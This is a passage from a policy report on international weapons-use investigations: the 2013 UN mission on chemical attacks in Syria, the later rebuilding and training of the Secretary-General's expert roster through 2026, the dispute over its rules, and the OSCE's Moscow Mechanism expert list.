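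States have rehearsed the political decisions even less. The Jordan exercise began after the imaginary Council had approved the inspection, so nobody had to win 30 votes over the opposition of a powerful state and its allies. Nor did any government have to decide whether to release its experts for a mission that might anger that state. The exercises show that surrogate inspectors can find planted evidence when they have time to prepare, but not how many of the 170 would come if the CTBTO called them at short notice.

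## The Syria mission and its lessons, 2013 to 2015

Before 2013, the UN had last used the Secretary-General's Mechanism in 1992, for missions to Mozambique and Azerbaijan. During Syria's civil war, the government reported that rebels had fired a rocket at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, on the morning of 19 March 2013. It said smoke from the rocket had killed 25 people and injured more than 110. The rebels blamed the government. On 20 March Syria asked UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon to investigate, and he announced an investigation the next day.

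### Five months of bargaining

The United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* contains the mission's final report and chronology. Ban appointed Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist, to lead the mission on 26 March. The team gathered in The Hague on 2 April, and an advance party flew to Cyprus on 7 April. The next day Ban said the mission could be in Syria in less than 24 hours, according to *Advance team for UN weapons probe ready within 24 hours to deploy*. The mission arrived in Syria on 18 August.

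The two sides could not agree on what the team would investigate. Syria wanted it to examine the attack at Khan al-Asal. But France and Britain, which suspected the Syrian government, had written to Ban on 21 March about that attack and two others, at Otaybah and Homs. The UN told Syria that Ban had to consider every credible allegation from a member state. CBW Events' *Syria and Chemical Weapons* (2018) records that on 6 April Syria's foreign minister suggested his government might accept a wider investigation under certain conditions. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later said Syria would consider other sites once the team had inspected the one near Aleppo, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow 'Hopeful' on Syria Chemical Weapons Inspections*.

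VOA reported that Syria also feared a repeat of Iraq, where Washington had used inspectors' suspicions to justify war. Ban's choice of leader probably did little to calm that fear, since Sellström had been a chief inspector for UNSCOM (Carnegie Endowment, 2014).

Lavrov blamed the delay on Western pressure and called Ban's failure to send the experts "absolutely unacceptable", according to *Lavrov Chastises West Over Syria Weapons* (Earle, 2013). He had a point, because in early April the team could have reached Khan al-Asal within three weeks of the attack. The team never got there, because the area was too dangerous to visit by the time it entered Syria. But if Ban had accepted Syria's terms, one party to the war would have decided which attacks the UN could examine.

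Ban's disarmament chief, Angela Kane, went to Damascus with Sellström in late July, and the UN and Syria settled the terms in an exchange of letters on 13 and 14 August. The team could investigate three incidents, at Khan al-Asal, Saraqueb and Sheik Maqsood, and could stay for up to 14 days, or longer if both sides agreed.

| Step | 1989 target | What happened | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
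| Syria's request to Ban's decision | 24 hours | 1 day (20 to 21 March) | None |
| Decision to a team ready to enter | 48 hours to departure | 18 days (to 8 April) | Choosing a leader, writing terms of reference, assembling the team |
| Ready team to arrival in Syria | None | 132 days (to 18 August) | Access |
| Ghouta attack to first site visit | None | 5 days (21 to 26 August) | Access and safety |
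| Last Ghouta site visit to report | "As early as possible" | 18 days (29 August to 16 September) | Laboratory work and writing |
| Second departure from Syria to final report | "As early as possible" | 73 days (30 September to 12 December) | Laboratory work and writing |

The dispute over access accounts for 132 of the 151 days between Syria's request and the team's arrival. Staffing explains at most the other 19, and probably fewer, because there was little reason to hurry while Syria was still bargaining. Once the two sides had agreed, the team reached Damascus in four days.

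While it waited, the team trained, questioned governments about their allegations and made two trips to Turkey. A woman from Saraqueb had died on the way to a Turkish hospital after an alleged attack on 29 April, and members of the team watched the autopsy. Several of her organs showed signs of sarin, a nerve agent. The 1989 guidelines had suggested working from a neighbouring country if the host refused access, and in this case the approach produced physical evidence. The team tried the same approach for Sheik Maqsood but could not reach any witnesses.

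### Who served, and why they did not come from the roster

Of the mission's 19 members, 13 came from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and five from the World Health Organization (WHO). Only Sellström came from outside the two organisations, so the roster of government nominees was at most a marginal source of members.

One reason was legal. The OPCW could not investigate in Syria on its own authority because Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW carries out. But when an alleged attack involves a state outside the treaty, paragraph 27 of Part XI of the Convention's Verification Annex requires the OPCW to put its resources at the Secretary-General's disposal if he asks. Its Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, had approved Ban's request by 27 March. The UN had also signed agreements on how to cooperate in such cases, with the WHO in 2011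 and with the OPCW in September 2012, six months before Ban's request.

The practical reasons were probably stronger. OPCW inspectors had trained together, had their own equipment and knew the same procedures. The mission used eight sets of OPCW procedures and instructions, for tasks from packing samples to managing inspectors' laptops. Government nominees would have had to learn these first. The final report lists appropriate training as one of three pillars of a modern investigation, but experts could still join the Secretary-General's roster without any training. The OPCW, by contrast, had been preparing for a possible task in Syria since 2012 (Trapp 2015, *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*).

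The selection also took nationality into account to avoid an appearance of bias. Diplomats told Al Arabiya that Ban wanted nobody from the Security Council's five permanent members. They expected most of the experts to come from Latin America, Asia and the Nordic countries, and none from Turkey or Arab countries.

A Russian deputy foreign minister insisted that the team include specialists from all five excluded powers, and China wanted it to be "fully representative", according to Beijing Review (2013). Russia's UN ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, was milder in Seed Daily's *UN excludes major powers from Syria chemical arms inquiry*, saying that he did not fully share the UN's view but that an objective team mattered most. RIA Novosti's *Syrian Opposition Rejects Russian Chemical Weapons Experts* (2013) reported that the main Syrian opposition coalition rejected Russian experts because Russia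 armed the government.

The 1989 guidelines did not require Ban to exclude these nationalities, and his rule was broader than the test-ban treaty's, which bars only nationals of the requesting and inspected states. The rule caused him little difficulty because the OPCW could supply enough inspectors from elsewhere. An AI investigation that excluded Americans and Chinese, however, would lose many of the people who know the most advanced systems. The final report names the members but gives a nationality only for Sellström, so it does not show how strictly Ban applied the rule. The team did include Arabic speakers, one of them a doctor who could read the hospital records.

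### Seven and a half hours in Ghouta

Three days after the team arrived in Damascus, rockets struck opposition-held suburbs in the Ghouta area. Dozens of governments asked for an investigation, and Ban told the team to make it the priority. Syria agreed on 25 August, and the fighting stopped for five hours a day from 26 to 29 August.

The United Nations (2013) published the team's findings on Ghouta on 16 September. The inspectors had spent two hours in Moadamiyah on 26 August, the day a sniper attacked their convoy, and five and a half hours in Zamalka and Ein Tarma on 28 and 29 August.

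With so little time, the inspectors relied heavily on local people. An opposition leader took charge of their security and movements. Doctors used the team's checklist to find 80 survivors with severe symptoms or a clear memory of the attack, and the team chose 36 of them to examine. Local medical staff drew the blood while inspectors watched. The opposition therefore had some influence over whom the team met, but it could not easily have faked the results. Two laboratories tested blood from 34 people. One found exposure to sarin in 29 of them and the other in 31.

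The team also took 30 samples from the impact sites and nearby areas, most of which contained sarin or related chemicals. It measured the rockets and estimated that one type could carry about 56 litres of liquid. People had walked over the sites and moved fragments before the inspectors arrived, which weakened some of this evidence. But the findings from the rockets, site samples, blood samples and more than fifty interviews agreed, and the team found "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets had delivered sarin.

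Inspectors kept the samples sealed or in their possession until 31 August, when they handed them to OPCW laboratory staff at Rotterdam airport in front of Syrian representatives. Over the whole mission, the team used laboratories in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland that the OPCW had already designated for this work. This was a clear improvement on Mozambique, where all three laboratories had belonged to the same defence establishments as the experts. However, Sellström and one of the 2013 laboratories were both Swedish.

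By the end, governments had reported 16 incidents. The team found enough credible information to investigate seven, and returned to Syria from 25 to 30 September to finish.

| Incident (2013) | What the team obtained itself | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Khan al-Asal, 19 March | Interviews and hospital records; no site visit | Credible information supports the allegation, but no independent verification |
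| Sheik Maqsood, 13 April | Almost nothing | Could not corroborate |
| Saraqueb, 29 April | Samples from the autopsy in Turkey | Evidence suggests small-scale use |
| Ghouta, 21 August | Rockets, soil, blood, urine and interviews | Clear and convincing evidence of large-scale use |
| Bahhariyeh, 22 August | Blood, which tested negative | Could not corroborate |
| Jobar, 24 August | A disturbed site; one positive blood sample out of four | Probable small-scale use |
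| Ashrafiah Sahnaya, 25 August | Blood, which tested negative | Evidence suggests small-scale use |

The strength of these findings depended largely on how soon the team could collect its own evidence. At Ashrafiah Sahnaya, five blood samples that the Syrian government said it had taken on the day of the attack tested positive for sarin. Samples the team took about one week and one month later were negative. DNA tests confirmed that the government's samples came from the alleged victims, but could not show when or how the sarin had entered the blood.

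The team would not rely on evidence from governments unless it could verify who had held it. Russia had a report of sarin in samples from Khan al-Asal, which supported Syria's accusation against the rebels. France had a similar report from Saraqueb, which supported the case against the government. The team studied both reports but relied on neither. Both governments had competent chemists, but the other side might accept samples only if an international team vouched for them.

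### No power to assign blame

Ban had asked the team to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, "not to find a perpetrator", as Sellström put it in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*. An earlier mission under the Mechanism, to Iran in 1986, had named Iraq. Ban's narrower instructions may have made it easier for Syria to admit the team, because the government could cooperate without the team judging its conduct.

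The governments then argued about who was responsible. Western diplomats and independent experts thought the report offered irrefutable evidence against the Syrian government, while Lavrov said it offered no such proof, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia says no proof Syria’s government carried out chemical attack*. The team had published the rockets' dimensions and markings and the directions from which some of them had probably come, so readers could draw their own conclusions about who had fired them.

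The team did not assign blame, but it was still accused of bias. According to Interfax's *Moscow expects new report of UN experts on chemical weapons in Syria* (2013), another Russian official wanted its next report to avoid "hastily-made or one-sided conclusions", which he thought the first material contained.

In August 2015 the Security Council created a separate body, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. UNODA called that task unique among UN and OPCW investigations. The body's mandate expired in 2017.

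### The lessons-learned exercise

In December 2013 Ban called for a review of the mission. UNODA ran it with money from donor governments and held workshops in Glion, Switzerland, and in New York. Kane briefed member states in March 2015, and the full report followed in May. According to UNODA's *High Representative briefs member States on the lessons-learned exercise* (2015), the recommendations fell into four groups:

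- **Activation of the Mechanism.** Ban had made his decision in a day, but he had no leader or agreed terms of reference ready, and settling them took up part of the next 18 days.
- **Unity and consistency of the mission.** The OPCW and WHO groups each had their own head, who signed the final report alongside Sellström. A disagreement between them could have split the team.
- **Strategic partnerships.** Kane called strong cooperation within the UN Secretariat, and with the OPCW and the WHO, indispensable.
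- **Information-sharing and training.** She wanted member states more involved, including in finding money for regular courses for the experts on the roster.

UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use* (2015) says the report supported the conclusion that the Mechanism was an "effective, impartial and objective tool". That is a fair judgment of the Ghouta investigation, although UNODA was reviewing a mechanism it runs. But the mission had hardly tested the roster, so its success is better evidence for borrowing a trained inspectorate than for keeping a list of government nominees.

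### The OPCW's inspectors and its list of experts

The OPCW's full-time inspectors spend most of their careers on routine work, such as checking the destruction of declared weapons. This gives them regular practice between emergencies, which neither the Secretary-General's nominees nor the test-ban surrogates can count on.

Part XI of the Verification Annex supplements the permanent staff with a small roster of experts for unusual cases. The Director-General keeps the roster, which lists qualified people whose specialities an investigation of alleged use might require. Member states receive the list and have 30 days to reject anyone on it in writing. When an allegation arrives, the Director-General picks the team from the inspectors, and may add people from the list if the inspectors lack necessary expertise. A munitions historian or a specialist in a rare poison could join for one case without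 the OPCW employing them for years.

This division of labour seems better than relying on a roster for the whole team. Listed experts need to contribute only their speciality, and the team can still deploy if one of them is unavailable.

A standing inspectorate has its own weaknesses, and Trapp found several when he reviewed the OPCW's next task in Syria, removing and destroying the country's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Convention in September 2013 under a plan negotiated by Russia and the United States. Üzümcü recalled in *Üzümcü* (Arms Control Law, 2014) that the OPCW had 13 days to prepare and that 60 inspectors had volunteered. But Trapp concluded that sixteen years of routine checks had left the organisation with a culture unsuited to emergencies and contingency plans that nobody had tested in practice. It had also lost expertise as its routine work shrank, and many of those who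 led the Syria operation had left or were about to leave. Everyone who went to Syria for the operation was a volunteer, so the OPCW depended on who was willing to travel even though it had its own inspectors.

Once Syria had joined the OPCW, the organisation could investigate there itself. From 2014 it did so through its Fact-Finding Mission, whose reports are listed in The Trench's *Chemical weapon disarmament in Syria*. By 2018 the OPCW's equipment store had three hours to get a team's kit ready, according to Oman Observer's *Inside the mission to rid world of toxic arms*, but access remained a problem. Green Cross International's *This is What Happens During a Chemical Weapons Inspection* describes how nine inspectors reached Damascus on 14 April that year, a week after an alleged attack on Douma, and how Syria and Russia then cited security problems and kept them from the site.

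Arguments about inspectors' nationality continued even when the inspectors were permanently employed. In April 2017 Russia proposed adding experts from Western countries, Russia and the region to an OPCW investigation, according to TASS.

### Why biology has no equivalent

The Secretary-General has no inspectorate to call on if someone reports a biological attack. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but created no organisation to check compliance. Its members spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol to set one up, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed. The US government argued that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and the country's drug companies.

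A biological inspectorate would also struggle to find enough routine work. The OPCW was built around declared stockpiles, which its inspectors could count and watch being destroyed over many years. Inspectors would have no comparable stocks of biological weapons to oversee, and a laboratory that could make biological weapons may look much like one that makes vaccines.

The WHO can fill only part of the gap. Its 2011 agreement with the UN lets it support an investigation, and its doctors and epidemiologists could help identify a disease and trace its spread. But the WHO depends on governments to report outbreaks promptly, and they might report less if its staff also collected evidence for weapons investigations. The Secretary-General would still need the experts on his roster to find out whether someone had released the disease deliberately.

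## Rebuilding the Secretary-General's roster, 2015 to 2026

After the Syria mission, UNODA and a group of supportive governments concentrated on preparing the Secretary-General's Mechanism for a biological attack. By 2024 the Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 members, so the OPCW would probably handle any new chemical case or at least help with it, as Jakob and colleagues point out. The Mechanism has never had to investigate an alleged attack with a living agent such as a bacterium or virus.

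### Who is on the list

In July 2026 the roster held 649 qualified experts, 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories, according to that month's issue of UNODA's newsletter for roster members and governments, *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). An earlier issue (2025) reported that over the four years to November 2024 the number of qualified experts rose by about 30 per cent, laboratories by 11 per cent and consultants by 230 per cent. The increase in consultants implies that there were only about 40 in 2020.

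The number of qualified experts has hardly changed since, rising from 638 in November 2024 to 649 in July 2026. It fell by 11 in the first half of 2026, while UNODA was checking its records. If the people who dropped off had retired or changed jobs, the roster is better without them.

The table gives the regional breakdown for November 2024 and Jakob and colleagues' count of the states that had nominated qualified experts. The Western group includes the United States, Canada and Australia.

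| Region | Qualified experts | States nominating them | Expert consultants | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 250 | 19 | 59 | 47 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 134 | 16 | 24 | 21 |
| Africa | 111 | 8 | 23 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe | 96 | 15 | 13 | 16 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 47 | 7 | 10 | 1 |

Sixty-five states, about a third of the UN's members, had nominated qualified experts, up from the 25 that answered the first request in 1983. The Western group still supplied 39 per cent of the experts and about half of the laboratories. Latin America and the Caribbean had one laboratory. If an outbreak in South America led to an accusation against the United States, the Secretary-General could find enough microbiologists from other regions, but he would probably have to send the samples to laboratories in Europe or Asia.

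The African governments that nominate experts send about 14 names each, slightly more than Western governments do. Persuading more governments to nominate experts would therefore improve the roster's geographic balance more than asking current participants for longer lists. UNODA has held workshops for this purpose, including one in Santiago in October 2024 for Latin American and Caribbean states.

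### Keeping it up to date

Once a year UNODA writes to every member state's mission in New York to ask for new nominations and corrections. Governments can answer at any time. In its December 2024 request, UNODA said the roster lacked people who could photograph a crime scene, manage evidence, interview witnesses or do police work, as well as specialists in plant pests, toxins, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. In November 2025 it again highlighted the fields where it most wanted nominations.

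UNODA wanted the AI specialists to help with biological investigations, not to judge what AI models can do. Jakob and colleagues suggest that the specialists could use AI tools to search trade records and other public data for signs that someone had bought the materials for an attack. They also suggest that the investigation team would need people who could recognise AI-generated disinformation about its work.

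UNODA also contacts roster members directly, and in April 2026 it asked them all to update their qualifications, experience, skills and contact details on standard forms. It is using the answers to identify which kinds of expertise the roster has and lacks, so that it knows where to look for more. This is overdue, because a list of 649 experts is of little use if nobody knows how many can investigate a crop disease. UNODA called the response "very positive" but gave no figure.

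UNODA held its annual call-out exercise, which covers laboratories as well as experts, in December 2024 and September 2025. Any government can ask how its own nominees did, but UNODA does not appear to publish the response rate. Its newsletters of January 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 don't give it, although UNODA said in the first that it hoped to raise the rate.

The nearest published figures, from November 2024, show that only 56 per cent of qualified experts, 72 per cent of consultants and 52 per cent of laboratories were in communication with UNODA. This included anyone who had responded or taken part in anything since December 2021, so an expert who answered one message in January 2022 and none after that would still have counted. The 56 per cent is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of experts who would answer an urgent call, and some of those who answered would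 be ill, busy or unable to get leave.

UNODA could publish the response rate with very little risk. Doing so might embarrass some governments and show a potential attacker how thin the roster was in places, but a single percentage for each category would reveal no names or nationalities. Without the rate, outsiders cannot tell whether the longer roster is also becoming more responsive.

### Training since 2022

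Governments have offered courses to the Mechanism's experts since 2009, but UNODA launched a structured programme only in 2022. New members start with an online briefing on the Mechanism, its past investigations and their role. The June 2026 sessions drew 126 people. The roster had 890 entries that year, but UNODA aimed the sessions mainly at members who had joined since the previous May.

Trainees then take a two-week basic course on how an investigation works, from assessing the allegation to writing the report. In Johannesburg in July 2026, staff of South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases taught protective measures, decontamination, and how to take and pack samples. Other instructors covered field security, interviewing and how to judge a witness's credibility. The 16 trainees then planned a mission in a fictional scenario, took samples, conducted interviews and wrote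 a report. The 2024 course at the same institute also used role players, mock newspaper articles and live television coverage.

UNODA does not expect people to learn new technical skills on the basic course. The skills courses, which are shorter, are for that.

| Course | Length | Latest known attendance | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic course | 2 weeks | 16 (July 2026) | The rules and all stages of a mission |
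| Field security | 5 to 7 days | 11 (May 2026) | Radio, road travel, captivity, first aid |
| Biological crime scenes | 5 days | 15 (November 2025) | Entering a contaminated site, sampling, evidence records |
| Sampling and transport | 4 to 5 days | 15 (November 2025) | Sampling plans, packing and shipping dangerous material |
| Transport only, online | 3 days | 15 (May 2026) | Packing, labelling and documents |
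| Interviewing | 5 days | Scheduled for October 2026 | Investigative interviews |
| Decontamination | 4 days | Scheduled for November 2026 | Cleaning people and equipment |

The interviewing and decontamination courses are recent additions. UNODA's *UNSGM-Newsletter, Issue 8, Jun 2024* (2024) announced the first of each.

The July 2026 basic course was the seventh since 2022. Three of the seven had 17, 16 and 16 participants. If the others were similar, about 115 people have taken the course, or roughly 18 per cent of the qualified experts. The share could be lower if some of these people have left the roster, or higher because others trained before 2022. At about 23 places a year, it would take more than twenty years to train everyone else, even if nobody left. The CTBTO, by comparison, trains people before it puts them on its list.

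Field security is the only course that experts must take before they can deploy. UNODA has run it six times. The three sessions with published numbers had 20, 12 and 11 participants, which suggests that about 85 people have taken the course through the Mechanism, or 13 per cent of the qualified experts. A few more may have qualified through other UN work. The shortage of trained experts seriously limits how fast a team can deploy. Under the 1989 guidelines, a team should leave within 48 hours of the Secretary-General's decision, and an expert who still needs the five-day course cannot do that unless the UN shortens or waives it.

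Eighty-five people could still be enough for one mission, since the team in Syria had 19 members. But the Secretary-General would need the right mix of specialists from acceptable countries, all free to travel in the same week. He might do better to choose 60 or 80 likely team members and train them thoroughly than to spread the training places across the whole roster. The 1989 guidelines similarly called for core teams that would train together.

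Training also goes out of date. The certificate for shipping infectious material lasts two years, so anyone who earned it in September 2024 had to renew it in September 2026. In October 2025 UNODA held its first refresher course, a week in Thailand that included people whose basic training was more than five years old. UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), the newsletter for the second half of 2025, quotes participants who thought the course was excellent. Most of the published evidence on the courses is similar feedback from participants. The shipping course has a written exam and the security course has an assessment, but there is little evidence of how much people learned or remembered from the other courses.

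The expert consultants have had less attention, although the Secretary-General would need them first, to help him decide whether an allegation is credible. UNODA scheduled a pilot workshop for them in Geneva in September 2026.

### Field exercises

Germany has organised two large exercises to test the Mechanism. The 2014 exercise tried a Danish idea of giving each task in an investigation to a small national team whose members had already worked together. One country might supply the samplers, for example, and another the interviewers. Jakob and colleagues report that the organisers later discarded this approach as not feasible. Colleagues who know each other waste less time, but a national team is easier for a hostile government to reject, and if the members all work for the same institute, they may all be unavailable at once.

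Germany planned the second exercise in two parts, for 2020 and 2022. The pandemic had stopped most in-person training, and by mid-2022 the field exercise had not yet taken place, according to UNODA's *UNSGM-Newsletter, Issue 4, Jul 2022* (2022). It was held in Berlin later that year and simulated a full investigation of an alleged biological attack. This time the head of mission and a core team divided the other experts into groups after selection, which is closer to how a real investigation would work.

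The exercise showed that the Mechanism could mount a biological investigation, but that the roster needed more people who could interview witnesses, deal with the press and analyse media reports. It also showed that experts needed more consistent training, and that the UN had to plan for police and health authorities investigating the same outbreak. A local health ministry, for instance, might want to disinfect a building before the UN team had sampled it. This is partly an organiser's view, because two of the three people who describe these results drew on research for the Robert Koch Institute, the German public health institute that evaluated the exercise. The list of weaknesses is still specific enough to be useful, and UNODA has since added courses that address several of them.

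Like the test-ban exercises, the Berlin exercise had a known date and a willing host, so it could not show how many people would have come at two days' notice.

UNODA planned a smaller pilot simulation in Brindisi, Italy, from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with money from Canada and the United Kingdom. No report that it went ahead seems to have appeared by 5 December.

### Testing the laboratories

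A biological investigation depends more heavily on its laboratories than a chemical one does. Finding sarin in a crater is strong evidence of an attack, because sarin does not occur in nature. Anthrax bacteria do occur naturally, so investigators would have to compare the microbe's genes with those of known strains, look for signs of engineering, and ask whether the disease had appeared in an unusual place, season or age group. Even an engineered microbe might have escaped from a legitimate laboratory by accident.

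An organiser tests laboratories by sending them samples whose contents it knows and comparing their answers. Partner institutes run these tests, not the UN itself, according to UNODA's *UNSGM-Newsletter, Issue 2, Jul 2021* (2021). The Robert Koch Institute runs the RefBio series, and in autumn 2024 it sent out one set of samples for toxins that cause food poisoning, one for plague bacteria and one for filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola. The next toxin samples were due to go out in June 2026, and the bacteria and virus samples in November. China led tests for the Mechanism's laboratories in 2022 and 2024, according to *中俄等18国发表联合声明* (闫, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huanqiu.

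These tests help the Secretary-General choose competent laboratories, but governments decide which ones to nominate. A nominated laboratory that has never taken a test remains on the list, and in 2024 almost half of them were out of contact with UNODA. The published accounts give the dates the samples were sent but not the laboratories' scores. Leaving out the scores is understandable, since publishing a poor one could discourage a laboratory from taking part again, but an accused government would want to know why it should trust the laboratories that analysed the evidence.

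The laboratories have also had to consider how to defend their results. Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory began a series of workshops for them in 2015 and held the tenth in September 2025. Participants noted that an automated test might be scientifically useful but hard to defend in a political dispute, because outsiders cannot see how it produced its result. Participants are also building a reference collection of genomes against which investigators could compare a suspect microbe. In September 2025 the Robert Koch Institute and the US State Department held a workshop that produced a handbook and a draft agreement between the UN and a laboratory, so that the two would not have to negotiate terms while samples were waiting.

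### Money and staff

Nearly all of this depends on voluntary contributions. In January 2025 UNODA thanked Canada, Spain, the United States and the European Union for money. A year later it warned that its partners' budget problems had made funding for 2026 less predictable. In July 2026 it thanked Canada, Germany, Portugal, South Africa, Spain and the United Kingdom for money or help in kind, but did not name the United States or the European Union. The US State Department had, however, paid for workshops run by other organisations in late 2025.

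Training has shrunk somewhat. Five courses in the second half of 2024 had 88 participants in total, while the three that UNODA reported for the first half of 2026, one of which ran into July, had 42. UNODA had planned more courses for the rest of the year, so the drop may not last. In March 2026 the British defence ministry gave an additional $847,500.

With so few donors, one government's budget cut can cancel a course. Critics can also object that most of the money comes from Western governments, some of which might one day make the accusation under investigation. But the donors do not choose the investigators or write the findings, and non-Western countries provide other support. South Africa has hosted five of the seven basic courses, and China has also contributed in kind. Regular UN funding would be more secure and look more neutral, but member states would have to agree on it, and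 those that dislike the Mechanism could then obstruct its budget.

The July 2026 newsletter lists five people on UNODA's team for the Mechanism, including the head of the weapons of mass destruction branch, who presumably has other duties. They keep track of 890 experts and laboratories, organise the courses, raise the money and brief governments. In a crisis they would also have to help assess the allegation, call up the team and coordinate with the rest of the UN. An internal task force of other UN departments, set up after the Syria mission, would provide legal, security and logistical help. Besides its agreements with the WHO and the OPCW, the UN has one with the World Organisation for Animal Health. These arrangements are a reasonable way to get more help, but very few people know the roster well enough to pick 20 names from it overnight, which someone would still have to do.

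### The dispute over the rules

Russia has been trying to change the Mechanism since 2020. In its first draft resolution in the General Assembly, it proposed that the 1989 guidelines be reviewed and that states deal with alleged biological attacks only under the Biological Weapons Convention. Under that treaty, a government takes a serious complaint to the Security Council, where Russia and the other four permanent members each have a veto. The draft would therefore have removed the Mechanism's main advantage, its independence from the Council.

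The draft failed, with 31 votes in favour, 67 against and 63 abstentions. Iran supported it as a whole but voted against the paragraph on the Security Council because it thought Western countries dominated the Council. Russia left the Council out of its next two drafts and asked only for a review. Both drafts failed, by 31 votes to 64 in 2021 and by 30 to 65 in 2022, with 77 abstentions each time. In the same years, Russia proposed separate investigation procedures under the Biological Weapons Convention, and these procedures would again have given the Council a role.

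On 20 October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states called on the Secretary-General to organise such a review, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. According to 闫's summary of their statement, the states argue that science has advanced and new threats such as chemical and biological terrorism have emerged, while governments have updated only some of the guidelines' technical appendices since 1990. António Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the decision will probably fall to his successor.

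Opponents of a review have argued that only the Secretary-General may start one, and that the guidelines are general enough to have worked in both Syria and Berlin. The 2026 statement addresses its request for a review to him, which partly answers the first objection. The deeper worry is Russia's motive. Russia has accused the United States and Ukraine of doing banned biological work on Ukrainian territory without offering credible evidence, and several governments regard its proposals as an attempt to undermine trust in the one body that could check such claims.

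Russia has a point about the age of the rules, which still don't require experts to declare conflicts of interest, for example. But the UN could add a declaration to the nomination form without reopening the guidelines themselves, because the form is in an appendix and the UN revised the appendices separately in 2007. It could add new laboratory methods at the same time. A full review would expose the Secretary-General's independence to renegotiation, and the 2020 draft shows how Russia wanted to change it.

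China's position looks less hostile than its signature might suggest. It nominates experts and laboratories, sends people to training and has organised laboratory tests, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to abolish the mechanism. Its support for a review could help if the review led to modest changes that China then defended. China's allies would find it harder to dismiss a finding that China had helped to make possible.

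### Proposals for permanent staff

Some people would prefer a permanent investigative capacity to a better roster. In 2006 the Blix commission proposed a small technical unit backed by a network of trained inspectors, an idea that would still fit the problem. More recently, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, has proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism in the Secretary-General's office. It would send a multinational team to find the source of a serious outbreak when the WHO's first investigation left the origin unclear.

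The new body would need less evidence to begin than the Secretary-General's Mechanism does, because nobody would have to allege an attack. This would fill a gap, since an outbreak can look suspicious for months before any government is willing to accuse another, and by then much of the evidence may be gone. Jakob and colleagues also see the gap, but think the plan's political, financial and technical feasibility needs more discussion. Their own recommendations are more modest: steady funding for training and more nominations from neglected regions.

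A permanent core of perhaps ten people, including someone qualified to lead a mission, a planner and a few senior investigators, would be much easier to justify than a full biological inspectorate, which would cost a lot and might have little to inspect. Between allegations, the core staff could run the exercises, visit laboratories and get to know the experts, work that UNODA's small team already struggles to cover. They could also have saved some of the 18 days that the UN took to get a team ready for Syria in 2013, but they would not have shortened the four months of argument over access that followed.

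## Expert lists used for fast findings by the OSCE and the WHO, 2009 to 2026

The best evidence on how quickly listed experts can produce a finding comes from two bodies outside arms control. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia, sends listed experts to investigate human rights and conduct in war. They usually report within three weeks of their appointment. The WHO calls experts from a roster to advise on whether an outbreak is an international emergency.

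### The OSCE's list

OSCE members created their procedure, the Moscow Mechanism, in 1991 but seldom used it at first. *Human dimension mechanism*, a record kept by ODIHR, the organisation's human rights office in Warsaw, shows nine uses up to 2020. Governments used the mechanism nine more times between March 2022 and May 2026, six of them over Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Each member state may appoint up to six experts, according to the official text reproduced by OSCE (2008). They should be "eminent persons" who can be expected to act impartially. The appointing state sets a term of three to six years, and nobody may serve more than two terms in a row. Old names are therefore removed in time, whereas listings on the UN Secretary-General's roster never expire. Wolfgang Benedek, a law professor at Graz in Austria who has served on three missions, points out in *The Moscow Mechanism of the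 OSCE* (2025) that the experts need no particular qualification.

An OSCE state can object to up to two of another state's experts within four weeks of their appointment. The appointing state may keep them on the list, but they can't work on any case involving the objecting state unless that state agrees. Under the test-ban treaty, a state may reject any expert. The OSCE's cap prevents a government that expects an investigation from blocking every expert it fears.

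By January 2025, only 19 of the 57 OSCE states had appointed experts to the Moscow Mechanism list, which held 84 people (Bílková and Šteinerte, 2025, *A New Era for the OSCE Moscow Mechanism Following the 2022 Invasion*). But a mission needs only one to three experts, so a list of 84 is much more adequate than it would be for a 40-person nuclear inspection. The list is public, and ODIHR's *List of Experts for the Human Dimension Mechanism* (2024) gives each person's name, post and term. Its Canadian entries include a law professor and a former head of Amnesty International Canada.

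### Starting a mission with or without consent

A state can invite a mission to examine a problem on its own territory, or agree when other states suggest one. It then chooses up to three experts from the list. None may be its own national or resident, or someone it appointed to the list, and no two may come from the same country. The experts should report within three weeks if possible.

Ukraine has used this route since 2022. A group of governments proposes a mission, and Ukraine agrees and chooses the experts. Russia has no say because the mission formally concerns Ukrainian territory, even though most of the conduct under investigation is Russian.

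Six other states can also impose a mission if the accused state has not set one up within ten days of being asked. Ten can impose one without asking first if they see a "particularly serious threat" to human rights commitments. The OSCE takes nearly all its other decisions by consensus, so this is a rare case in which the accused state and its allies have no veto.

The accusing states then name one expert, called a rapporteur, and the accused state has six days to name another. Those two choose a third. If the accused state names nobody, the first rapporteur works alone and has two weeks to report. A government that boycotts the process therefore gives up its influence over the team without stopping the investigation. It can still refuse to let the team in, because nobody can enforce its obligation to cooperate.

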